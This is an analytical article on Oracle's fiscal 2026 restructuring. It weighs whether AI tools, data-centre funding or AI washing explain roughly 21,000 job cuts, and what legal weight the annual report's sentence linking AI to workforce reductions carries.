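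Oracle recorded $1,779 million of restructuring expense in fiscal 2026, about six times the $299 million of the year before. The income statement line is higher in both years, at $1,838 million and $374 million, because it also includes some other operating expenses. The $1,779 million is slightly less than the cost of the 2026 plan alone because Oracle also lowered its estimates for older plans by $25 million.

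The table shows the 2026 plan as of 31 May 2026, in millions of dollars. The amounts still to be recorded are the expected total minus the amount already recorded.

| | Expected total | Recorded | Still to be recorded | Recorded but unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | 786 | 659 | 127 | 219 |
| Hardware | 83 | 78 | 5 | 29 |
| Services | 399 | 307 | 92 | 149 |
| Other | 835 | 760 | 75 | 170 |
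| **Total** | **2,103** | **1,804** | **299** | **567** |

Of the amounts in the last two columns, only the $299 million was available for cuts that Oracle had not yet recorded. The $567 million is mostly severance that Oracle owed for cuts it had already recorded, so it isn't a sign of new ones. By coincidence, Oracle's entire restructuring expense for fiscal 2025 was also $299 million.

Services accounts for 31% of the remaining $299 million but only 17% of the costs recorded so far. "Other", which includes severance for developers and administrators, accounts for 25% of the remaining amount and 42% of the recorded costs. Based on these figures, the next cuts would fall more heavily on consultants and less on programmers than the earlier ones did. But Oracle may not have updated the estimate, since the expected total and its split between the businesses are the same as CRN reported in March,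 before the large round of layoffs.

### How many jobs would $299 million cover?

Dividing $1,779 million by the 21,000 jobs gives about $85,000 a job. At that rate, $299 million would cover about 3,500 more departures, or 2.5% of the 141,000 people Oracle employed at the end of May.

This is only a rough estimate. The 21,000 is a net figure, so $85,000 is not the average cost of a dismissal. The money would cover about 5,000 people if the true average was $60,000, or about 2,500 if it was $120,000. Restructuring costs also include the cost of ending contracts, as well as severance.

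Oracle might also need some of the money for employees who had already left. During fiscal 2026 it added $164 million to its initial estimates of what cuts under the plan would cost. Another increase of that size would use up more than half of the $299 million without anyone else losing a job. Oracle also expected to spend "up to" $2.1 billion, so it could end up spending less.

But headcount could fall further without any new expense. For example, Oracle had probably by 31 May recorded severance for the 491 people in its Washington state notice, so their departure on 1 June would lower the next staff total without using any of the $299 million.

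The June figures therefore pointed to further cuts in the thousands, provided that Oracle left the plan's budget alone.

### Oracle enlarges the plan

Less than three months later, on 11 September 2026, Oracle raised the plan's expected cost by about $700 million, to about $2.8 billion, evidently in its 10-Q for the quarter to 31 August. *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Oracle's explanation that the increase was for "additional actions that we expect to take". Oracle had described the enlargement of its previous plan in the same words, apart from the tense.

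"Set aside" is misleading, because Oracle had raised an estimate and had not yet recorded the $700 million as an expense. Stanciuc also reports that Oracle had already booked around $2.1 billion, but that was the plan's old ceiling and doesn't match Oracle's accounts. Oracle had recorded $1.8 billion by the end of May, and Oracle (2026) reported only $94 million of restructuring and other expenses for the next three months. An AI-generated news brief, 金融界's *甲骨文披露2026财年重组计划成本上限增至约28亿美元，称重组旨在提升运营效率、整合AI* (2026), gives about $167 million for the plan alone. Both figures could be right if gains or lower estimates elsewhere offset part of the plan's cost. With either figure, the total recorded by the end of August was between $1.9 billion and $2.0 billion.

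That left $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion. At $85,000 a job, this would cover about 10,000 departures, nearly three times the June estimate. This calculation has the same weaknesses, but the difference shows that the June budget was a poor guide to Oracle's eventual plans.

This doesn't mean Oracle was holding something back in June. According to the same brief, management added the extra measures after 31 August. Some planning must have come earlier, because in August Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs weeks after spending most of its $2.1 billion* relayed a report that more layoffs were coming and that some teams would shrink by double-digit percentages. But that was well after the annual report, and in June Oracle had at least told investors that the cuts would continue.

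Oracle's restructuring costs were low over the summer, at $94 million compared with $415 million in the same quarter of 2025. But low costs in one quarter don't reliably predict low costs in the next. Oracle recorded less than $200 million in the three months to February 2026 and then more than $800 million in the three months to May.

The September results also covered the first full quarter after the March layoffs. Compared with a year earlier, sales and marketing expenses fell 12% and research and development expenses fell 4%, while revenue rose 30%. Employee-related expenses in research and development had risen over fiscal 2026 as a whole, so the later fall supports the view that the timing of the layoffs had hidden some of the savings. Stanciuc reports that Hilary Maxson, Oracle's chief financial officer, told analysts that "simplification and efficiency actions" were helping to protect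 profit margins.

### The September layoffs

On Monday 14 September, the next working day after the filing, Oracle began another round of layoffs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*, cites a Business Insider report based on three affected employees and a copy of the email. Oracle told the affected staff that it had eliminated their roles as part of a "broader organizational change", the same phrase it had used in March.

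Oracle did not disclose how many people it dismissed. Kanchwala writes in *Oracle Has Begun Another Round Of Layoffs* that several teams reportedly lost double-digit percentages of their staff. This matches the August report, but Kanchwala gives no total. A team of ten that loses two people has shrunk by 20%, so we can't infer much about the size of the round from a few such teams.

The best evidence of who lost their jobs comes from *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026). CRN reviewed dozens of LinkedIn posts by self-identified former employees and found cuts in engineering, customer success and other functions. The cuts affected NetSuite, the health records business Cerner and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. The posts show that the cuts were broad, but not which group lost the most people, because some kinds of employees are much more likely than others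 to announce a layoff on LinkedIn.

It is surprising that Oracle Cloud Infrastructure is on that list, because its revenue had just grown by 121% in a year. *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (Hale, 2026) reports that Oracle was also still hiring for AI and data centre roles. This fits the annual report, in which Oracle said that experts in AI computing were hard to find.

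The same cuts may have led to more departures later in Europe. Under European Union law, an employer planning large-scale redundancies must first consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities. The dismissals can't take effect until at least 30 days after that notice, and member states may extend the wait to 60. Stanciuc reports that Oracle had already eliminated around 500 of its roughly 4,000 jobs in Romania in June, after cutting about 400 in late 2025.

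Oracle did what it said it would do under the existing plan, which it enlarged instead of starting a new one. It is much less clear whether AI continued to reduce the workforce. 金融界's *一边加码AI投入一边努力控费！甲骨文(ORCL.US)2026财年重组成本再增7亿美元* (2026) reports that Oracle linked part of the plan's costs to the introduction of AI in some functions. But Oracle had already described the plan that way in June, so the wording is not new evidence about the September cuts.

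No further company-wide round of cuts had made the news by early December 2026. Oracle's next 10-Q, which it normally files in mid-December, should show how much of the extra $700 million the company has recorded. Oracle publishes its total headcount only in its annual report, so the next figure is due in June 2027.

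## Did AI take over the work, or did the cuts help pay for data centres?

Oracle lists AI as a cause of job cuts, but AI can lead to cuts in two different ways. Programmers who use AI tools may get the same work done with fewer colleagues. Or a company may spend so much on AI data centres that it looks for savings elsewhere, in which case nothing has replaced the people who leave. It's also possible that Oracle would have made much the same cuts anyway, and cited AI to make an ordinary restructuring sound better. Critics call this AI washing.

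If AI tools replaced workers, the cuts should be deepest where the tools are most capable, and the remaining staff should produce at least as much as before. Oracle shouldn't need to refill the posts or hire contractors to do the work.

If Oracle cut jobs to help fund data centres, the cuts should grow as spending rises further above income, spare the data centre business and add up to a savings target, whether or not the departments that lost staff can keep up with their work.

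If attributing the cuts to AI is mostly AI washing, we would expect the cuts to fall on businesses that Oracle already had reason to shrink. We would also expect Oracle's remarks about AI to be vague and to appear where they will impress investors.

Both explanations can be true. A savings target can determine how many jobs go, while AI tools affect which jobs a manager thinks she can spare. Bloomberg's report in March gave both reasons for the cuts Oracle was then planning.

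The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) treats the sentence in the annual report as an admission that the layoffs are connected to the AI building programme. The two may well be connected, but the sentence is only about AI replacing workers.

### Can fewer people do the same work?

The evidence that AI saved labour at Oracle comes mostly from its executives. In March the company said that AI code generation had made its development teams smaller and that it was building applications "for more industries at a lower cost". On a call with analysts that day, according to CIO Dive, Oracle gave the example of three customer experience applications that small engineering teams had built using AI. Oracle had used one of them to launch a new website.

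This suggests that small teams can build new products with AI. It doesn't show that Oracle could shrink its existing teams without losing anything, because a company can also write more software when software becomes cheaper to make. The executives also didn't connect the tools with layoffs. BenefitsPRO (2026) reports that on the call they neither confirmed nor denied that job cuts were coming.

By June, after the layoffs, Oracle was saying less about this. Its 10 June results statement does not mention AI coding tools. On that day's call, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said such tools had "completely changed the game" and that Oracle saw "no slowdown in our own demand" for them, according to the machine-generated transcript in Moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*. He said this to argue that the world needs more data centres, and nobody on the call linked the job cuts to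 AI. Chief financial officer Hilary Maxson attributed lower operating costs to "efficiency actions in our cost structure".

The most specific example of replacement is a second-hand account in The Next Web, which cites a report in Time that automated systems supervised by three senior architects had taken over the work of 47 database administrators in Austin. If this is right, it's a clear case of AI doing people's jobs. But The Next Web could not confirm it from Oracle's disclosures, and 47 jobs are a tiny part of 21,000.

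Two studies from 2026 address more generally how much programming labour AI can save. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) covers 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

That is good evidence of how much code was written, but weaker evidence of its value. Developers who are told to double their output have a reason to split their work into smaller changes, and a pointless change can stay in the code for years if it does no harm.

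According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review it and test it, so faster coding may just leave more work waiting at the next step.

But even 30% would be a lot for Oracle. Its research and development staff fell by 14% in fiscal 2026. If each remaining developer could put out 30% more releases, the smaller department would produce about 12% more than before, which is roughly what Oracle meant by building more software with fewer people. Neither study shows that this happened at Oracle, but they do show that AI could plausibly account for a fall of that size in development. They provide much less evidence about sales, where Oracle cut a larger share of its staff.

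### What the expenses show

Oracle's annual expenses are a poor test of either explanation because the March layoffs came so late in the fiscal year. An employee costing $150,000 a year who left on 31 March saved Oracle at most $25,000 in fiscal 2026. The quarterly figures are more useful. The table uses the results Oracle published in June and September to compare revenue and four types of expense with the same period a year earlier.

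| | Fiscal 2026 | March–May 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +17% | +21% | +30% |
| Sales and marketing | −4% | −10% | −12% |
| Research and development | +4% | −2% | −4% |
| Services | 0% | +1% | −4% |
| General and administrative | +1% | −5% | 0% |

After the layoffs, Oracle was spending less on most of these activities while its revenue grew faster. This is weak evidence of a large gain in productivity, because most of the new revenue has little to do with the people in the table. Revenue grew by $10.0 billion in fiscal 2026, and $7.9 billion of that came from cloud infrastructure, which depends much more on chips than on salespeople.

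The pattern of savings doesn't point clearly to AI either. Spending fell about three times as fast in sales and marketing as in research and development, although the evidence that AI saves labour is much stronger for programming.

The services business looks at first like a stronger case of AI replacing workers. Its revenue rose 10% in fiscal 2026, while its expenses, excluding stock-based pay and some other costs, fell 1%. Its profit margin rose from 19% to 27%.

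Based on the annual report, Oracle spent only about $17 million less on labour in this business once the extra contractors are counted. Bad debts (unpaid customer bills) fell by $53 million, which helped profits about three times as much. Nearly all of the improvement came from the extra revenue. AI tools may have helped the consultants serve more customers, or Oracle may have charged more or kept the consultants busier.

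Employee-related expenses in research and development rose by $234 million, so the annual accounts don't show that AI reduced Oracle's labour costs there either.

### Did Oracle need the money?

Oracle's capital expenditure rose from $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025 to $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, mainly because it was expanding its data centres. Its operations brought in $32.0 billion in cash, leaving free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion. The shortfall was $394 million the year before (Fortune, 2026).

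Oracle covered the gap mostly by borrowing. It issued $43.0 billion of senior notes (a type of bond) and $5.0 billion of preferred stock. It also raised $4.9 billion by selling investments, mainly its stake in the chip company Ampere.

Analysts had linked this spending to job cuts before the March layoffs. Capacity's *Could Oracle cut 30,000 jobs to fund AI data centre growth?* (2026) reports TD Cowen's estimate that Oracle's contract with OpenAI could require $156 billion of capital spending. The bank thought layoffs might free up $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow. Quinn's *Oracle Eyes Mass Layoffs to Fund Data Centre Push* adds that several US banks and equity investors had been reluctant to finance data centres linked to Oracle. TD Cowen also thought Oracle might sell Cerner, its health records business.

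The estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion looks too high for a single year. For 20,000 to 30,000 jobs, that is between $333,000 and $400,000 a job. Oracle spent $20.6 billion in fiscal 2026 on research and development, sales and marketing, services and administration, excluding stock-based pay, which uses no cash. That is about $170,000 for each person in those departments, even with advertising, equipment and contractors included. The bank's figure would make more sense as a total over two or three years.

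If each job costs Oracle $150,000 a year, 21,000 fewer jobs would save it about $3.2 billion a year. This is less than 6% of its capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 and about 13% of the cash shortfall. Oracle paid nearly twice as much, $5.8 billion, in dividends that year.

The actual savings may be smaller. In the three months to August 2026, Oracle spent $389 million less on sales and marketing, research and development, and services than a year earlier, or about $1.6 billion at an annual rate. That figure leaves out savings on support and data centre staff, because Oracle reports their pay together with the cost of running the data centres. Pay rises and new hires will also have hidden some of the savings.

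So the job cuts could not have paid for more than a small part of the data centres. But Oracle pays to build a data centre once and saves the salaries every year, so it is fairer to the funding explanation to compare the savings with the yearly cost of the debt. The fixed-rate notes that Oracle issued in fiscal 2026 cost it about $2.4 billion a year in interest, less than the $3.2 billion. In the summer quarter, Oracle's total interest expense was $505 million higher than a year earlier, and the $389 million saving would have covered about three quarters of the increase.

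The savings also protected Oracle's profit margins, which matter to lenders and shareholders. A new data centre costs money before it earns its full revenue, so a company that opens many at once looks less profitable for a while. On the June call, Maxson said the new data centres had reduced Oracle's gross margin (what remains of revenue after the direct costs of providing its products), but lower operating costs, beginning with sales and marketing, had more than made up for it. She also said that keeping Oracle's investment-grade credit rating was one of the company's priorities.

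This is the best evidence for the funding explanation, although Maxson was describing the effect of the savings and did not say they were the reason for the layoffs. The September results fit her account. By Oracle's preferred measure, which excludes stock-based pay and restructuring costs, its operating margin was 42% in the summer of 2026, the same as a year earlier. Without the lower spending on those three activities, it would have been about 40%.

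Oracle says in management's discussion that it reinvested some of the savings in its cloud business. That also fits the idea that the cuts helped pay for data centres, but the statement is too general to show that Oracle cut jobs in order to build them.

But it is hard to argue that Oracle had no choice. Some analysts expected it to need more than $100 billion to complete its data centres, but Magouyrk told investors it would need less, perhaps substantially less. Oracle said that by June, customers had prepaid for or agreed to supply $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts. It also ended fiscal 2026 with $31.9 billion in cash and securities, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

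Oracle's finances then improved further. Over the summer it sold $20 billion of new shares, and its free cash flow for the quarter was about minus $5 billion, compared with minus $11.5 billion in the three months to February. Even so, it began another round of job cuts on 14 September. If Oracle had been cutting jobs only to get through a cash shortage, it might have stopped by then.

On the other hand, $11.4 billion of the cash that came in that summer was customers' prepayments, and Oracle still had much to build. Its capital expenditure for the quarter was $28.5 billion, more than three times the previous summer's. IANS's *Oracle begins fresh layoff round as AI infrastructure spending soars* (2026) discusses the September cuts alongside this spending and mentions unconfirmed reports of 7,000 to 10,000 job losses. Even cutting 10,000 jobs at $150,000 each would save only $1.5 billion a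 year, about 5% of that quarter's capital expenditure.

Oracle seems more likely to have cut jobs to protect its margins and credit rating than because it had run out of other ways to raise money.

The distribution of the cuts across teams gives this some support. The Next Web reported in June that Oracle had largely spared its cloud infrastructure and AI teams, and that some of them had grown, while health, older software products and revenue operations had lost many people. This weakens the idea that AI tools determined who left. Programmers in cloud infrastructure can use the same tools as those in health software, so both groups should have shrunk if the tools had made programmers unnecessary in general. However, the cloud teams could have had enough new work to keep everyone busy, and the September cuts did reach them.

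In March, The Next Web collected posts from employees who described cuts of at least 30% to entire teams in two units. Similar percentages across different teams look more like a target set by management than an assessment of what AI could do in each team. But the posts are weak evidence because they come from Reddit and Blind, a forum where employees write anonymously.

### Was AI only a label?

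People who doubt AI's role in the layoffs can point to ordinary reasons for Oracle to cut jobs. After the March layoffs, the technology analyst firm Constellation Research wrote that Oracle was "clearly choosing GPUs over people" (GPUs are the chips used in AI data centres). The firm thought it was not yet clear whether AI had made Oracle more efficient or the company just needed to cut costs.

Constellation Research also suggested that Oracle may have been returning to a normal size after buying Cerner, a $28.3 billion purchase completed in June 2022. Oracle's annual reports show that it employed about 143,000 people just before the purchase and about 164,000 a year later. In May 2026 it employed 141,000, close to the number before the purchase. On this view, the fall can be explained without AI tools or data centres.

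An estimate from TD Cowen, which The Next Web reported in June, supports the same conclusion. The bank thought Oracle had dismissed 8,000 to 10,000 people from its Cerner-based health business. That would be equivalent to 38% to 48% of the net fall in headcount. Oracle doesn't publish staff numbers for the health business, so the estimate is hard to check.

Having too many people after an acquisition explains why Oracle had jobs to cut, but not why it waited until fiscal 2026 to cut most of them. Oracle still had 162,000 employees in May 2025, almost three years after the purchase, and then lost 21,000 in twelve months while its restructuring expense rose sixfold. Better AI tools and much larger data centre bills both arrived at about the time of the cuts.

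The explanations may also overlap in the health business, where Oracle is preparing an entirely new, AI-based version of Cerner's hospital system. If AI tools help write it, Oracle could truthfully attribute layoffs there to a product change, the delayed effects of an acquisition, or AI.

Sceptics also argue that Oracle has a motive to credit AI for the cuts. Investors would much rather hear that AI has made a company efficient than that the company is trying to reassure its lenders. Oracle also sells AI products that it says are meant to give customers "leaner business processes", and becoming leaner itself helps Oracle advertise them.

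The March statement, which was promotional and contained no figures for the labour saved, fits this suspicion fairly well.

The annual report fits less well with the idea that Oracle wanted to present the cuts as a success for AI. The obvious occasion for that was the June call, where executives talked to analysts about AI at length but did not connect it to the cuts. Oracle made the connection twelve days later in the report's list of risks, just before warnings about damaged morale and lost knowledge. Companies have little to gain by boasting there, and they have reason to be careful because the SEC has brought cases over false claims about AI.

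A sceptic could answer that the June sentence only repeats the marketing claim from March in more cautious words. Oracle had already told investors that AI let it manage with fewer people, and its lawyers may have wanted the annual report to mention this for consistency. The note to the financial statements makes this somewhat less likely, because Oracle describes AI adoption there as part of the restructuring plan, though without any figures.

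Pure AI washing seems unlikely, because Oracle had been using coding tools that can save labour and had less reason to exaggerate in a risk factor than in a press release. But it is quite possible that AI played a small part and that the March statement made it sound larger. The cost of the data centres explains the timing and breadth of the cuts better than AI tools do, especially in sales. The argument that AI tools contributed is strongest in development, where they could have made it easier to manage with 7,000 fewer people.

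### What data would separate the explanations?

The most useful evidence would be records from individual teams, including how much software each one released and how many faults customers reported. If the teams that adopted the tools early could shrink without releasing less or worse software, while similar teams without the tools could not, then AI did replace labour. The records would need to cover the period before the layoffs as well as after, because a team that has just lost a third of its people may keep up for a few months by working longer hours.

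Budget documents would help to test the funding explanation. If Oracle's finance department set a savings target in dollars and managers then looked for jobs to cut, that would support it. AI is a better explanation if managers first reported that their teams needed fewer people and the finance department added up the savings afterwards. The plan's original documents, from the summer of 2025, would be the best check for AI washing, because they would show which cuts Oracle had planned before it began to mention AI.

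It would also help to know what happened to the work. If Oracle gave it to contractors, moved it to cheaper countries or advertised the same jobs again a few months later, AI didn't take it over. Oracle publishes some of this information, such as the extra spending on contractors in services, but not enough to trace particular jobs. It also doesn't publish its spending on AI tools for its own staff, which should rise if AI is replacing employees.

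Without such records, outsiders can watch what Oracle does when money is less tight. That may take a while, because Maxson told analysts in June to expect about $70 billion of capital expenditure in fiscal 2027, after customers' prepayments and some timing effects, compared with $48 billion on the same basis in fiscal 2026. If Oracle hires salespeople and developers again once the data centres bring in more cash than they cost, it probably let many of their predecessors go to save money. If it grows without them, that would be only weak evidence that AI took over the work, because by then the tools will be better than the ones Oracle had when it made the cuts.

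## What legal weight does a statement in an annual report carry?

Oracle could be sued over a materially false statement about AI and jobs wherever the statement appeared, including in a press release or an email to a journalist. If the statement is in the annual report, Oracle's top executives have also personally certified it, and investors have extra ways to sue. This makes it likely that some people at Oracle have lost their jobs because of AI, but it does little to establish how many.

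### What Oracle has to disclose

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of rules for the text of company filings, governs risk factors. Under the text in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* (2025), a company must discuss the material factors that make investing in it risky and explain concisely how each one affects the company. Legally, information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule discourages warnings that could apply to any company.

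Oracle put its sentence about AI in a risk factor about the disruption that restructurings can cause. It has therefore told investors that this disruption is a material risk, but not necessarily that the job cuts due to AI are material on their own, because a company can include supporting details in a risk factor.

Item 105 covers how risks could affect the company, so it didn't require Oracle to explain why it had cut jobs. Item 101 covers the staff total. Since 2020 it has required companies to describe their workforce, including the number of employees, where this is material to understanding the business. It doesn't require them to say how many people they dismissed or why the total changed. Oracle could therefore meet both requirements without linking the fall of 21,000 employees to AI.

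The SEC first published guidance on risk factors in 1964, for "speculative" securities, and required them for all offerings in 1982, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. It extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, supported that extension as a commissioner. In a February 2026 speech, he recalled expecting two or three pages on what worries management most (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). He now calls risk factors disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers". Oracle's risk factors fill nineteen pages.

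### Who is liable for a false statement?

The broadest rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers press releases, interviews and calls with analysts as well as filings. An investor who sues must show that the company knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it, and that it caused her loss. She must also have relied on the statement, but courts usually presume reliance for widely traded shares, on the theory that the price reflects what the company has told the public.

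Oracle therefore took some legal risk in March, when it announced that AI let it build more software "with fewer people", and again in June, when it gave the BBC its explanation for restructuring the development group.

The annual report adds two certifications under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In the first, Oracle's two chief executives and its chief financial officer must each certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no untrue or misleading statement of material fact. This covers the risk factors. In the second, they certify that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who signs the second knowing it is false faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the violation is wilful.

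The certifications are limited by what the signers know. Nobody expects the head of a company with 141,000 employees to have checked why a particular support agent lost her job, but he takes a legal risk if he signs a report knowing that a sentence in it is false.

Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies only to documents that companies file with the SEC. An investor who sues under it doesn't have to prove intent. Instead, the defendant must prove that it acted in good faith and didn't know the statement was misleading. But the investor must prove that they actually relied on the statement when trading, because courts don't presume reliance as they do under Rule 10b-5. That makes class actions very difficult, so investors seldom use Section 18.

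When a company attaches its quarterly results statement to a Form 8-K, the SEC normally treats the statement as "furnished" rather than "filed". The distinction affects which laws apply.

| | Annual report | Furnished results statement |
|---|---|---|
| Executives certify it under Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | No |
| Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Yes |
| Section 18 of the Exchange Act | Yes | No |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Yes, if it becomes part of a prospectus | Only if the company chooses to include it in a prospectus |
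| Protection for forward-looking statements | Yes, except in the financial statements | Yes, except in the financial statements |

Investors can challenge a false statement more easily than an omission. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that private investors can't use the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements to sue over a pure omission, even when SEC rules required the missing information. If AI had saved so much labour that Oracle should have described the trend in management's discussion, leaving it out would not be enough for such a lawsuit, although the SEC could still act. Investors would have a better case if the omission made something else Oracle wrote misleading.

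These laws protect people who trade securities. A dismissed engineer can't use them to challenge Oracle's account of why she lost her job unless she bought or sold Oracle's securities and lost money because of a false statement. She might be able to cite the AI sentence in an employment case, because US courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it.

Oracle's shareholders can take the company to court over statements in its annual report. In September 2025 the SEC stopped objecting to companies that go public with a rule sending shareholder disputes to private arbitration. But Delaware, where Oracle is incorporated, had already prohibited such rules for federal securities claims, as SEC Chairman Paul Atkins noted.

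### Did the $20 billion share sale bring in a stricter law?

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells new securities is liable for a material misstatement in its offering documents even if the mistake was innocent. Investors generally don't have to show that they relied on the statement. Directors and the banks that sell the securities are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

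An annual report can become part of these offering documents. Oracle's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), dated 2 February, offered up to $20 billion of new shares, which five banks could sell gradually at market prices. It incorporated Oracle's fiscal 2025 annual report, which has no sentence about AI and job cuts. It also incorporated every report Oracle would file with the SEC before the offering ended.

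On 10 June Oracle still listed the $20 billion share sale among its plans for fiscal 2027, and in September it announced that it had completed the sale during the quarter from June to August. The annual report of 22 June became part of the prospectus for any shares sold from that day on. Oracle did not give the dates of the sales, but only three weeks of the quarter had passed by 22 June, so a large part of the sale probably came afterwards. The five banks also had a reason to question Oracle about the report before they sold more shares, though they may not have spent much time on one sentence about AI.

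The prospectus excludes anything Oracle furnished to the SEC rather than filed. From the Forms 8-K that accompanied its results in June, September and December 2025, Oracle incorporated only the item headed "other events". If it treated its March 2026 results the same way, Section 11 applied to the more guarded sentence in the annual report but not to the March claim about building software "with fewer people".

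This made little practical difference to most shareholders, though. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Section 11 protects only investors who can trace their shares to the offering. Oracle's banks could sell the new shares through ordinary trades on the New York Stock Exchange, where they would mix with almost 2.9 billion existing ones. At the share price quoted in the prospectus, the new shares would have made up about 4% of the total. Someone who bought on the exchange that summer could rarely prove that her shares were new ones.

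Tracing is easier for a sale that Oracle held in the autumn, because investors who bought at the offer price know where their securities came from. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) reports that Oracle announced plans on 2 November to raise another $20 billion from bonds and new shares. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reports that it priced about 86.2 million shares at $116 each. Large companies normally make such sales with a short-form prospectus, which must incorporate the latest annual report. Investors would still have to show that the sentence was false and material, and Oracle could avoid paying damages by proving that something else had caused their losses.

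### "May continue" and "have resulted"

The two halves of the AI sentence have different legal protection. Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements in 1995 because companies were reluctant to publish forecasts that could get them sued. It protects a company from private lawsuits if the company identifies a statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings with it, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. The safe harbour doesn't stop the SEC from bringing a case.

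Oracle's remark that AI "may continue" to reduce its workforce is about future operations, so it can qualify for the legal protection given to forward-looking statements. Oracle hardly needs that protection, because the wording doesn't commit it to further cuts. The remark could be misleading if Oracle had already decided in June on further cuts due to AI and was presenting them as only a possibility. There is no public evidence of this.

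The words "have resulted" describe a past fact, which the safe harbour doesn't cover. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Quality Systems* (2017) that a statement about the past or present remains unprotected when a company combines it with a prediction.

Oracle stated the connection between AI and the job cuts as a fact. It could have softened the claim by writing that it "believes" AI contributed to them. Courts are more lenient towards sincerely held opinions than towards statements of fact, and the cause of a job cut is partly a matter of judgement.

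Note 7 to the financial statements, where Oracle describes AI adoption as part of its restructuring plan, has even less protection. The safe harbour excludes financial statements, and the auditor's opinion covers the notes. The note is therefore the first place to look for Oracle's most legally exposed remark about AI and restructuring. But it is less direct than the risk factor, because Oracle didn't write in the note that AI had reduced the workforce.

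Risk factors also help protect the company's other forecasts. In the February prospectus, Oracle lists the savings it expects from the 2026 Restructuring Plan among its forward-looking statements. If those savings fall short and investors sue, Oracle can point to its warnings that restructurings may reduce productivity and that the savings may not materialise. Lawyers therefore have a reason to write such warnings even when management isn't especially worried.

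### Why a lawyer might insist on "have resulted"

A warning that something could happen may be misleading if it has already happened. Two cases against technology companies have made lawyers particularly careful about such warnings.

In 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had put users' private data at risk. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that such problems could harm its business. Alphabet didn't disclose the flaw, and said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5, and a lower court dismissed the case, as A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Reverses In Part Dismissal Of Putative Class Action* (2021) explains.

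The Ninth Circuit revived part of the lawsuit in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). According to Cooley PubCo (2021), the central problem was a risk factor "framed in the hypothetical" when the events had allegedly already occurred. The court decided only that the case could go ahead, not whether Alphabet had deceived anyone. Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies must disclose in their risk factors that a risk "has come to fruition in the past". The Court declined to hear the case, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it.

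The second case concerned Facebook, which had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data. Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over these warnings, even though the scandal had not yet hurt Facebook's business when the company published them. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it, which left the ruling in place.

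The SEC had already taken a similar view in 2019, when it brought an enforcement action against Facebook over the same kind of wording (*Hypothetical Risk Factors*, 2021). Facebook paid $100 million to settle.

Federal appeals courts disagree about when a risk warning is misleading. According to an article on the legal website Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit declined to follow the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states from Michigan to Tennessee and has been much less willing to treat such warnings as misleading. Neither court's rulings are binding in Texas, where Oracle has its head office. But Oracle also has offices in California, where an investor could well sue under the Ninth Circuit's stricter approach, so it makes sense for Oracle's lawyers to write for the strictest court they might face.

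After the Alphabet ruling, Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to add a disclaimer that listing a risk doesn't mean it hasn't already happened. Companies can also reduce their legal risk by admitting the problem. According to the article on Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit distinguished Alphabet from a company in an earlier case that had acknowledged it was already having the kind of trouble it warned about. Oracle's phrase "have resulted, and may continue to result" is a similar acknowledgement.

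If AI had already led to job cuts at Oracle, saying only that it "could" would have resembled Facebook's wording. "Have resulted" therefore suggests that someone at Oracle knew of actual cases. But the same court rulings give lawyers a reason to use that wording after even a handful of job losses, since admitting to them does little harm. The phrase is good evidence that AI led to some job cuts, but not that it led to many.

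Oracle's quarterly reports of September and December 2025 are only weakly comparable to Alphabet's. They did refer investors to older risk factors while the restructuring was under way, but those risk factors didn't mention job cuts caused by AI, so they couldn't have presented such cuts as merely hypothetical.

### A vague sentence is hard to prove false

An investor would have to show that AI had led to no staff reductions at all to prove the first half of Oracle's sentence untrue. Oracle could rebut that claim by pointing to a single team that shrank after it began using an AI tool.

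She could argue instead that the sentence was technically true but misleading because it made AI's role sound larger than it was. She would then need to explain how a sentence without a number, a date or a department gave her a particular impression of scale, and show that Oracle's share price fell when the truth came out. Such a case seems very unlikely to succeed.

Oracle also risked little by including the sentence. A company may be sued for leaving out a risk if something goes wrong, but warning too much brings, at worst, some unflattering headlines. Nobody audits risk factors, so a warning in a 10-K is weaker evidence than its official setting suggests, even though the penalties for lying there are severe.

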